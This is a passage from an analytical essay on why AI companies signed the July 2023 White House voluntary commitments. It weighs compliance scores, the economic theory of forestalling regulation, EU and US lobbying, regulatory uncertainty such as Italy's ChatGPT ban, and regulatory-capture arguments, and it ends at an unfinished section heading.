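Wang and colleagues tried to measure this for all 16 companies that eventually signed. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text. For example, they split the promise to protect model weights into secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access. They then looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two of the four researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and all four discussed the disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the team attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording.

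The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, but their scores varied widely.

| Company | Overall | Red-teaming | Securing weights | Rewards for finding flaws | Public reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
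| Google | 77% | 67% | 33% | 50% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 67% | 100% | 71% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 86% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 0% | 50% | 71% |
| Inflection | 37% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 43% |

The 16 companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, because it counts Palantir as 0% in one place and 100% in another. The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%, but those that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

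These scores measure disclosure, because a company got a point only if it had published enough evidence that it met the indicator. But apart from the commitment to publish reports, the companies never promised to tell the public how they were keeping their word. Inflection's zero for red-teaming could mean that it tested nothing, or that it tested and published nothing about it. The scores on weights are especially hard to interpret, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this point but note that at least one company met each of the indicators on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

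The scores can also be too generous. The researchers relied on the companies' own accounts and gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected.

There is little other evidence on compliance. For the first anniversary, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the magazine found more progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research than on information sharing and reporting. In July 2026 EPIC, a privacy group, told the FTC that all seven had failed to live up to their commitments (*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, 2026).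 But its only source was the magazine's 2024 article, so it adds no new evidence. There appears to be no later scoring of the companies against the 2023 text.

Even a perfect record of compliance would not show that the pledge had changed companies' behaviour. Wang and colleagues have no scores from before the signing to compare with their 2024 scores. Part of their search went back to the start of 2023, so it could include work that a company had done months before it signed. They also scored only companies that signed. To estimate the pledge's effect, a researcher would need to compare how much the signatories improved after July 2023 with how much similar companies improved without signing.

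The difference in scores between early and late signatories doesn't fill this gap. The companies that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%, well below the July group, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fit the July companies' business practices better. If so, the highest-scoring companies may have been those that had to change the least to meet the commitments.

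## Did the companies sign to forestall stricter laws?

Economists have theorized since the 1990s that companies make voluntary commitments to forestall stricter laws, and this fits part of what happened in 2023. In Europe, where a binding law was close, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft lobbied to narrow it. In the United States, where the companies signed the pledges, Congress wasn't close to passing anything comparable. Forestalling can still explain why they signed, but mainly because the pledges required so little of them.

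### How a pledge can forestall a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled forestalling with pollution as their example. Their model has three stages.

1. Firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, which may be none.
2. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, both sides pay for lobbying, and the result determines how much more the firms must cut.
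3. The firms make and sell their goods, with whatever costs the first two stages have left them.

Campaigning is expensive for consumers, who have to inform themselves and organise before they can even start lobbying. Firms can take advantage of this. Consumers will stay out of politics if

*benefit of the voluntary cut ≥ benefit of the cut they would win by campaigning − cost of organising and lobbying.*

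A voluntary cut can prevent a law even if it is smaller than the cut the law would require. Firms will make that cut if it costs them less than fighting over the law and then obeying it.

The size of the cut depends on how serious the threat of a law is. If organising costs consumers too much, there is no threat and the firms do nothing. As organising gets cheaper, the firms have to make larger cuts to forestall a law. If it gets very cheap, forestalling the law may cost the firms more than the law itself would, and they may stop trying. The model therefore predicts voluntary restraint when a law is a real possibility but not a near certainty.

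Voluntary action can also weaken a law without preventing it. In the model, consumers campaign less hard once they have received a voluntary cut in pollution, and firms that have already paid for one resist further cuts harder. Under certain conditions, both consumers and firms end up better off than if they had fought over a law, partly because neither side has to pay for the fight. But Maxwell and colleagues assume that the voluntary cut is binding, for example because a firm has built it into its factory, whereas the July 2023 commitments were much easier to abandon.

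Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, studied a situation closer to that of July 2023, in which a government negotiates with polluters under the threat of a law. They found that with a single firm, some agreement always benefits both sides. The agreement is generally stronger when the law is more likely. By that logic, the weak commitments of July 2023 suggest that the companies didn't think a strict law was very likely, although the White House may simply have asked for little.

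A made-up example shows the calculation from the company's side. Suppose that a law would cost a firm 100 and has a 50% chance of passing, so the firm expects to lose 50. A pledge would cost it 10 and cut the chance to 35%, which lowers the expected loss from the law to 35. The firm saves 15 for a price of 10, so it signs. In general, a firm gains by signing if

*cost of the pledge < fall in the chance of a law × cost of the law.*

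### Why not let the others sign?

A smaller firm might lose only 40 from the same law. The same fall of 15 percentage points would save it 6 on average, which is less than the pledge costs. If larger firms sign and the chance of a law falls anyway, the smaller firm saves the 6 without paying for a pledge, which economists call free-riding.

The larger firm is also tempted to free-ride. Suppose six competitors have signed and brought the chance down to 37%. The larger firm's signature would lower it only to 35%, saving the firm 2 at a cost of 10. Maxwell and colleagues found that free-riding makes forestalling possible in fewer situations when firms act separately than when they coordinate. Forestalling is still possible, because a firm will contribute if the whole effort would fail without it. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, also found that some firms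 have a reason to join an agreement even though others free-ride.

Free-riding was less of a problem in July 2023 than it is in these models. The White House dealt with seven named companies, so none of them could stay out unnoticed. The pledges also put little burden on the companies. If that burden is 1 instead of 10, the larger firm gains from signing even when its signature saves it only 2.

Maxwell and colleagues also looked for forestalling in practice by studying 17 toxic chemicals whose release no law restricted at the time. American factories cut their releases of these chemicals by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The researchers measured the threat of regulation by membership in conservation groups, and found that states with more members per person had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped. They allowed for the possibility that pollution itself affects how many people join. The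 measure is indirect, though, since conservation groups can also pressure a factory through bad publicity or lawsuits.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The classic case of an industry regulating itself is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. A few years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at a careless company also hurt careful ones.

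Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but the codes did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. No outsider had to check the reports, and the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

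King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They collected emissions data from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for a facility of its size in the same line of business. Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, as were companies that polluted more than their peers.

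Members improved no faster than non-members. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but the researchers were cautious about this result because it disappeared when they controlled for fixed differences between firms. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so chemical companies were cleaning up whether or not they had joined.

This result is compatible with the findings of Maxwell and colleagues, who used the same federal register of toxic releases. Companies may well have cut pollution because they feared regulation, even though joining a voluntary programme led to no measurable further cut. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's own safety institute, which was backed by a federal regulator that could shut down a plant. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from well-informed outsiders. The chemical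 industry later moved partway in that direction. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Responsible Care is better evidence of what such programmes achieve than of why companies join them. King and Lenox describe companies protecting a shared reputation, but a bad reputation can lead to regulation, so this motive is hard to separate from a wish to forestall stricter laws. Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that Union Carbide used the programme as a reason for refusing stricter environmental practices. The case does show that companies can run a large voluntary programme for years without its members doing better than non-members. Like the first version of Responsible Care, the July 2023 commitments had no outside checks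 or penalties.

### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use and put the heaviest duties, such as traceability and human oversight, on systems with uses it called high-risk. European legislators spent much of 2022 and 2023 arguing about whether to treat general-purpose models, which have no single use, as high-risk.

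Perrigo (2023) reported in Time on documents he obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. They show that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they were worried that the law would classify general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper with several requests.

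- The law should not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT's model, was not a high-risk system "by itself", though others could put it to high-risk uses.
- Legislators should drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for authentic human work. OpenAI thought that another part of the law, which required labels on AI-generated content, was enough.
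- Developers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.
- Some uses in employment and education should escape the high-risk category, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions that a person would then review.

The European Parliament approved its version of the law on 14 June 2023, before final negotiations with the member states. That version did not class general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and it no longer contained the amendment that OpenAI opposed. Instead, developers of "foundation models" (powerful models trained on large quantities of data) had a shorter list of duties: to assess risks, prevent their models from generating illegal content and disclose their use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported this separate category. Sarah Chander of the campaign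 group European Digital Rights concluded that the company "got what they asked for". But Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same, so the documents don't show how much OpenAI's own lobbying achieved.

Altman was touring world capitals at the time and calling for global regulation. In London in May 2023, he told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the law. He soon withdrew the remark and said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI told Perrigo that European policymakers had asked for the white paper, that the law had changed a great deal since then, and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

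The white paper shows that OpenAI wanted a lighter law in Europe, but not that it signed a pledge in order to prevent legislation. In one passage that comes closer to showing this, OpenAI described its own safeguards at length, called its approach "industry-leading", and then objected that the law might still cover all its general-purpose systems. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, read this as a request to trust OpenAI to regulate itself. He added that the company refused when anyone proposed making its existing safeguards a legal minimum. If he was right, OpenAI was offering voluntary measures in place of legal ones ten months before it signed the White House commitments.

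The requests are less hypocritical than they look. Altman asked the Senate to license much more capable future models, whereas the European law would have applied to products that OpenAI was already selling. A person can consistently want strict rules for future models and light rules for current products, though this combination would also burden OpenAI least.

### What Google and Microsoft wanted from the same law

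Google and Microsoft had opposed duties on general-purpose models for longer. *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that Google told European commissioners in the summer of 2022 that such systems were "purpose neutral" and not themselves high-risk. Microsoft signed an industry letter that year arguing that the law needed no section on general-purpose models. Both companies wanted the duties to fall on whoever put a model to a risky use. Those users were often smaller companies, which had no control over how the developer had trained the model.

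Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, tracked the lobbying through 2023 using official records and leaked or released documents. Its *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials that year, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, told the group that in March, four months before the signing, members of Microsoft's ethics team had argued for voluntary commitments instead of mandatory ones. This is unusually direct evidence that a signatory preferred pledges to law, but it comes from one politician's memory of a meeting, and she favoured a stricter law than Microsoft did.

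Two months later, Microsoft proposed US licences for highly capable models. It may have changed its mind, or different teams may have held different views. Its European position papers from the second half of 2023 accept some legal duties for foundation models but try to limit them. Readers can compare these papers with what Microsoft and Google promised at the White House.

| Subject | The July 2023 commitments | What the companies asked of European negotiators |
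|---|---|---|
| Which models | Mostly those more powerful than the current frontier | Microsoft: only the most capable models. Google: only the most capable, when someone deploys them for high-risk uses |
| Outside experts | Independent experts take part in red-teaming | Microsoft: remove the references to independent experts |
| Identifying AI content | Audio and images, but not text | Microsoft: images, audio and video only. Google: deepfakes only |
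| Copyrighted training data | No commitment | Microsoft and Google: remove the duty to disclose it |

On three of the four subjects, the pledges commit the companies to about as much as they were willing to accept in law, or less. That would help companies that wanted the pledges to become the model for later legislation, but it would also happen if the pledges and their positions on legislation both reflected their honest views about which duties made sense. For example, such views could reflect the fact that text is harder to mark reliably than images.

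The exception is outside experts, whom Microsoft promised in Washington to use but asked European legislators not to require. A company that fully intends to use outside experts might still prefer to choose them and set their terms. But a company trying to forestall stricter laws would want to keep its promise voluntary, and one that feared its competitors' carelessness would have had a reason to want outside experts required for every company.

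Google also embraced a voluntary scheme in Europe, the AI Pact, under which companies would regulate themselves until the AI Act took effect. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met Commissioner Thierry Breton in May 2023 to announce the pact. The Commission itself promoted it, and nobody presented it as a replacement for the law. In October, Google went further than Microsoft and asked negotiators to reject a proposed tier of extra duties for the most advanced models.

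### Lobbying in Washington

In 2023, more than 450 organisations reported lobbying the US federal government on AI, up from 158 the year before, according to figures from the research group OpenSecrets cited in Tech Newsday's *Lobbying hits new records amidst discussions about AI* (2024). Gizmodo's *The AI Industry Has a Not So Secret Weapon* (2024) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. The campaign group Public Citizen counted more than 3,400 individual lobbyists, up 120%, and found that most worked for companies or their trade groups.

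These figures are weak evidence of why the seven companies signed. Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024) found that only 20% of the lobbyists represented the technology industry, while the rest represented 16 other industries. OpenSecrets' total of $957 million in lobbying spending is even less useful, because it includes spending on other issues. The counts also don't show which side the lobbyists took.

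Some observers expected the pledges to slow legislation. On the day of the signing, Axios wrote that they fell well short of several bills before Congress and could become a reason to "slow-walk" stricter laws. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in early 2024. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or steering what lawmakers discuss, as an important way for the industry to influence policy. Some gave the White House commitments as an example. Most of the experts worried more about weak or no regulation of companies than about too much. But the researchers deliberately excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the interviews show how the companies' conduct looked from outside.

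### Was there a law to forestall?

The pledges were an odd way to stop legislation, because the government that asked for them was also asking for laws. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulation replaced them. The White House said at the same time that managing the risks of AI would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement", according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Zients said the administration would ask Congress for the authority to make the companies' actions permanent. A company that signed was therefore helping to write what might become the first draft of a law. That gave it a reason to keep the commitments mild, but signing would have been risky for a company that wanted no law at all.

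Several signatories also kept asking for legislation. Microsoft, for example, called for licensing, and Anthropic's Amodei called for compulsory tests four days after the signing. BSA, a software trade group founded by Microsoft, said it still wanted AI regulation, although it had lobbied in Europe to move duties from developers to users. A company risks little by asking for laws if it expects Congress to ignore the request. But Amodei's testimony would have been a poor way to persuade Congress that pledges were enough. There is less reason to doubt that Google wanted to forestall stricter laws, since it opposed a new American agency.

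A bigger problem for the forestalling theory is that Congress posed so little threat. It had held hearings, and Senator Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, was urging quick action, but the bills that Axios listed were narrower than a licensing law: one on AI and biological risks, one on automated management of workers, and a draft under which companies would certify their own systems. By autumn, OpenSecrets was reporting on lobbying under the headline *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall*. An executive order was a more immediate prospect. The White House was already preparing it, and Biden signed it in October, but officials described it as a supplement to the pledges.

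The lack of a later law doesn't show that the pledges prevented one. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, proposes that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has already ruled out stronger measures. If so, the poor prospects for a law would explain the pledges. This is consistent with the account White House officials gave in 2023, that they went to the companies first partly because regulation is slow.

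A company would pay less to forestall an unlikely law, but it would still pay something. If the firm in the earlier example, which would lose 100 under a law, faced only a 5% chance of one, a pledge that removed the threat completely would save it 5 on average. It would refuse to pay 10 for that pledge. But if a pledge cost 1, it would be worth signing even if it only cut the chance from 5% to 3%. The July 2023 commitments were much closer to the cheaper pledge. A small hope of delaying or softening a law could have been reason enough to sign them, but so could almost any other small gain.

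## Did the companies want rules because uncertainty is expensive?

A company about to spend a great deal of money may want a law, rather than try to forestall one, so that it knows which rules will apply to what it builds. The AI companies faced plenty of legal uncertainty in 2023, and several asked for consistent international rules. The July 2023 commitments resolved very little of that uncertainty, so a wish for clarity explains the requests for regulation better than it explains the pledges.

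### What it is worth to know the rule first

Suppose a firm can invest 100 in a new model. The investment will return 160 under a mild rule and 60 under a harsh one, and the firm thinks the two rules are equally likely. If it has to invest before it knows the rule, it gains 60 half the time and loses 40 half the time, so on average it makes

*½ × 60 − ½ × 40 = 10.*

If it learns the rule first, it invests under the mild rule and keeps its money under the harsh one:

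*½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30.*

Clarity is therefore worth 20 to the firm. The rule is no milder on average, so the whole gain comes from avoiding a bad investment.

Clarity has this value only if it can change what the firm does. If the harsh rule still allowed a return of 110, the firm would invest either way and would gain nothing from knowing the rule in advance. Once a firm has spent the 100, it will take whatever return it can get, so for that investment it cares only about how mild the rule is.

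The firm also wouldn't prefer just any rule to uncertainty. It makes 10 on average if it invests before it knows the rule, and nothing if it knows in advance that the rule will be harsh. It wants the question settled soon, but it also hopes the rule won't be harsh.

### Italy switches off ChatGPT

Even without an AI law, the companies were subject to existing laws. On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, known as the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which predates ChatGPT.

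Ten days earlier, a fault had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. *Italy bans ChatGPT until OpenAI makes the hit A.I. respect Europe’s privacy* (Meyer, 2023) describes the Garante's broader objections. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had identified no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT also sometimes produced false information about real people. OpenAI said it believed it complied with the GDPR, but disabled the service in Italy. It risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its global revenue, whichever was higher. Meyer reported that OpenAI had projected revenue of less than $30 million for 2022, so the maximum fine could have taken most of a year's revenue.

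In April, Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out the regulator's conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to publish a clear privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users their age. It could no longer rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and had to choose between their consent and "legitimate interest", which can allow an organisation to use data without consent if its reasons outweigh people's interests. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, according to Chan's *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (2023). But OpenAI still didn't know whether its training had been lawful, because the Garante had reserved the right to investigate its choice of legal basis later.

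Three years later, OpenAI still had no final answer. The Garante fined it €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the court ruled only that the case had passed to the Irish regulator once OpenAI had a recognised base in Ireland. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no such base, so every national regulator in the European Economic Area could act against it separately. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that no other European authority had published a final decision about the launch.

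The same commentary describes OpenAI's launch as showing "a clear disregard for basic data protection requirements". If that is right, part of the trouble in Italy came from OpenAI not following known rules, and a clearer law would not have prevented that part.

### Bard, the FTC and other open questions

Google released its chatbot, Bard, in about 180 countries before offering it in the EU. It attributed the delay to uncertainty about whether Bard complied with the GDPR, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's AI Chatbot Bard Gets Belated European Release* (2023). But when Google planned a launch for mid-June, the Irish regulator said it had received neither a detailed briefing nor an assessment of the privacy risks, as Silicon Republic reported. Google could probably have shortened the delay by sending the documents sooner. On 15 June the British regulator, the ICO, also asked for copies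 of any such assessments in a letter (ICO, 2023).

Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, after giving users more information and more control over their data, according to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). The uncertainty continued after the launch. GZERO Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google’s AI models* reported that the Irish regulator later opened an inquiry into PaLM 2, the model behind Bard.

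Also on 13 July, eight days before the White House signing, the Washington Post revealed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. The agency had sent the company a civil investigative demand, which ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* compares to a subpoena before a lawsuit. The FTC was asking whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive practices over privacy and data security, or over risks of harm to consumers, including to their reputations. The law firm Mintz (2023) thought the inquiry could lead to fines or a consent decree, a binding settlement.

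It wasn't certain that the FTC had the power to make its demand to OpenAI. A letter to the agency, posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, cited the demand as evidence that the FTC was exceeding its authority. The inquiry has no known public result.

In the month before the FTC inquiry became public, several groups of plaintiffs sued OpenAI over privacy and intellectual property, according to Rothwell Figg's *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* (2023). American courts had not settled whether a developer needed permission to train a model on copyrighted work. It was also unclear whether someone who used a model to commit fraud would be solely liable, or whether the developer or the business that had built a product on the model could be liable too. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so each state could write its own.

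Future law was just as hard to predict. *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023) compared three versions of the EU's AI Act in March 2023. The Commission's original proposal required little more of chatbots than basic transparency. The member states wanted to regulate general-purpose systems like high-risk ones if they could become part of a high-risk system. Two leading members of the European Parliament wanted outside audits of models such as GPT-4 and similar duties for companies that substantially modified them. A developer planning a model for European customers could therefore face something like either the mild or the harsh rules in the example, and had no date for finding out which.

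### What the companies said about predictability

Microsoft made the most explicit case for common standards. In June 2023, Smith (2023) asked in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* for a system in which an AI product certified as safe in one country would also qualify as safe in another. He compared this to aviation, where common standards mean nobody has to refit an aeroplane between Brussels and New York. He supported a voluntary international code as an "interim solution" until laws such as the AI Act took effect. The code he wanted would have included licences for highly capable models, so it was not especially light.

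Google's *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence* contains a longer list of requests for clarity. Google wanted regulators to publish detailed guidance on how existing law applied to AI. It wanted governments to clarify who is liable when someone misuses a model and to adopt a "common lexicon". It also wanted trade agreements to prevent "fragmented or differentiated treatment" of AI in different places.

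OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), filed with the US Commerce Department in June, was briefer. In it, OpenAI strongly supported efforts to harmonise what governments expected of AI developers. It also offered voluntary commitments on testing before release, the origin of content, and trust and safety, "even before new laws are fully implemented". News had emerged three days earlier that the White House was working on such commitments, so the offer may have reflected talks already under way.

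OpenAI also suggested that developers could need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than any already shown to be safe. A firm that wants to know the rule before it invests would prefer this to a licence for release, because the government would decide before the firm had paid for most of the training. But this would help only if the firm could predict what the licensing agency would accept.

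### Mark Zuckerberg's call for internet regulation

Mark Zuckerberg had made a similar request in March 2019. In *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet*, Zuckerberg (2019) asked governments for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability (letting people move their data between services). He wanted more countries to adopt privacy laws like the GDPR, and preferred a common global framework to "regulation that varies significantly by country and state". In *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet*, Meyer (2019) called this a huge shift and linked it to the GDPR and to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

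Zuckerberg asked other governments to copy the GDPR, already one of the strictest privacy laws in the world, so he was not only asking for lighter rules. He did want some favourable terms, such as no duty to store data locally. He also asked lawmakers to settle questions the GDPR had left open, including how it should apply to artificial intelligence.

By July 2023 Congress had still not passed a general privacy law. Europe had passed new rules, but these also created uncertainty. Meta kept its new app, Threads, out of the EU that month because it wanted more time to learn how officials would enforce a ban on combining data across platforms, according to a source quoted in The Peninsula's *Google's AI chatbot Bard finally receives its long-awaited release in Europe* (2023).

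Zuckerberg's question about AI stayed open even longer. In June 2024, under pressure from the Irish regulator, Meta paused its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum commentary, this dispute led European regulators to issue their first joint opinion on AI training in December 2024. Meta resumed in May 2025 with more privacy protections. It had waited nearly a year for enough clarity to proceed, even though the GDPR had applied across the EU for about seven years. A law shared by many countries may therefore still leave companies unsure what they can do.

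### What could voluntary pledges clarify?

The July 2023 commitments could not change any law. The White House text describes them as consistent with existing laws, so those laws still applied, with the same uncertainties.

| Open question in July 2023 | What the pledges offered |
|---|---|
| May a developer train on personal data? | Research on protecting privacy, but no answer |
| May a developer train on copyrighted work? | Nothing |
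| Who is liable when someone misuses a model? | Nothing |
| Will states pass conflicting laws? | Nothing |
| How will the FTC treat AI companies? | New public promises that it might try to enforce |
| What tests will future laws require? | A list of risks, without methods or pass marks |
| What AI content will future laws make companies label? | A possible model covering audio and images |

The pledges were more useful as a draft of future duties. The text describes them as designed to advance a legal regime for generative AI, and Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* suggested that they might be a strong guide to what later regulation would cover. They could also have helped align foreign rules. Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023) reported that the White House had consulted 20 other governments about them, at a time when the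 G7 countries were discussing common approaches and Britain was planning a summit on AI safety.

A draft is worth something to a firm only if it predicts the law well enough to change the firm's plans. In the earlier example, suppose the pledges hint at which rule is coming and are right 80% of the time. After a hint of a mild rule, the firm expects to make 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40 = 40, so it invests. After a hint of a harsh rule, it would expect to lose 20, so it doesn't invest. If the two hints are equally likely, the firm makes 20 on average, which is 10 more than by investing without a hint. But if the hint is right only 60% of the time, the firm averages 10, the same as without it.

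The pledges probably gave companies only a weak hint about future regulation. Congress didn't have to follow them, and the law firm Slaughter and May pointed out that they gave little detail about what the testing would involve or who would do it. They did give companies and officials some shared vocabulary, such as a common meaning for red-teaming. That would make later negotiations easier, but a company still wouldn't know whether it could sell its next model.

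### Clear rules or light rules?

Companies often ask for rules that are both clear and mild, and they have good reason to. In the example, learning the rule in advance raises the firm's average profit from 10 to 30, but a guaranteed mild rule would raise it to 60. Google wanted clear copyright rules that allowed "appropriate and fair use" of protected work. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reduce legal uncertainty by treating AI training as a legitimate interest, according to PPC Land. That would make the law clearer and more favourable to developers.

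A company's reaction to a clear but strict rule is better evidence of its motive. The duty to disclose copyrighted training material was fairly clear, yet Microsoft and Google both asked European negotiators to remove it. Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe because he feared it couldn't comply with the law, which suggests that strictness worried him more than vagueness. But Microsoft also asked for licences, which would have added real duties to its own business, and that is hard to explain by a wish for light rules alone.

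Some requests fit both motives. Google wanted proportionate penalties and "reasonable opportunities to cure issues", meaning a chance to fix a violation before being penalized. These terms would make any law more lenient, but would also protect a company that had honestly misunderstood a new rule.

A third possibility is that the companies cared most about influencing the rules. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* described Altman's request as a smart manoeuvre, because a company that expects regulation may as well welcome it and help shape it. A company that wanted influence might accept a vague law if it expected to sway the officials who would fill in the details, whereas a company that wanted predictability would want those details in the law itself.

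Investment records would be better evidence than any of these requests. If uncertainty was expensive, internal papers should show that companies cancelled projects or postponed them until they knew the rules. The public record includes delayed releases in Europe and a four-week interruption in Italy, but no case of a company declining to build a frontier model because there was no law. The companies' later campaign for federal preemption provides another test. A company that mainly wanted one predictable rule should have accepted a strict national law to replace differing state laws.

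## Would licensing have burdened rivals more than the leading companies?

A company may ask for a strict rule because it expects the rule to hurt its competitors more. In 2023 many critics thought this was why AI companies wanted the government to require licences for powerful models. A fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget, which partly supports their view. But few startups could afford to build a model that would have needed a licence. The rivals with the most to lose were well-funded companies near the frontier, especially those that published their models' weights.

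### Why would an industry want regulation?

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that regulation usually exists because an industry wanted it, and that it mainly benefits that industry. An industry could ask the state for subsidies instead, but these attract new firms, which then take a share. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control who could enter. For example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. He also cited interstate trucking, where the number of licensed companies had fallen for decades even though freight grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications for new licences arrived each year.

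Industries also use regulation against substitutes for their products. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler compared weight limits in 48 states and found higher limits where farmers owned many trucks and where railways mostly carried freight long distances, over which trucks competed less.

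Economists now associate Stigler's article with regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase in it. According to a critique in ProMarket, he overclaimed by presenting industry control as the rule. His own evidence includes a case in which regulation favoured small firms. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than their output would give them in a market.

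A leading firm can gain from regulation even if no competitor closes. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modelled a dominant firm with many small competitors. If a rule raises the small firms' costs, they produce less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if

*rise in the market price > rise in its own cost per unit.*

If a rule adds $3 to the small firms' cost per unit and $1 to the dominant firm's, and the price rises by $2, the dominant firm earns $1 more on each unit. It gains immediately, whereas a firm that tries to ruin its rivals by cutting prices has to lose money first.

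A rule that is the same for everyone can still burden rivals more than the leading companies. Salop and Scheffman cite an industry-wide wage contract that raised small firms' costs more because they relied more on labour, while the dominant firms relied more on machinery. They also mention that a mandatory product standard could shut rivals out while costing the leader almost nothing.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, was surprised that some companies were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally when the legal sellers were shut. The Baptists gave the public a good reason for a law that also made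 the bootleggers money.

In Yandle's theory, the Baptists can be sincere, and they don't need to coordinate with the bootleggers. A single AI company could even contain both, such as a chief executive who fears the technology and a sales director who would welcome fewer competitors.

### When is a licence worth its cost?

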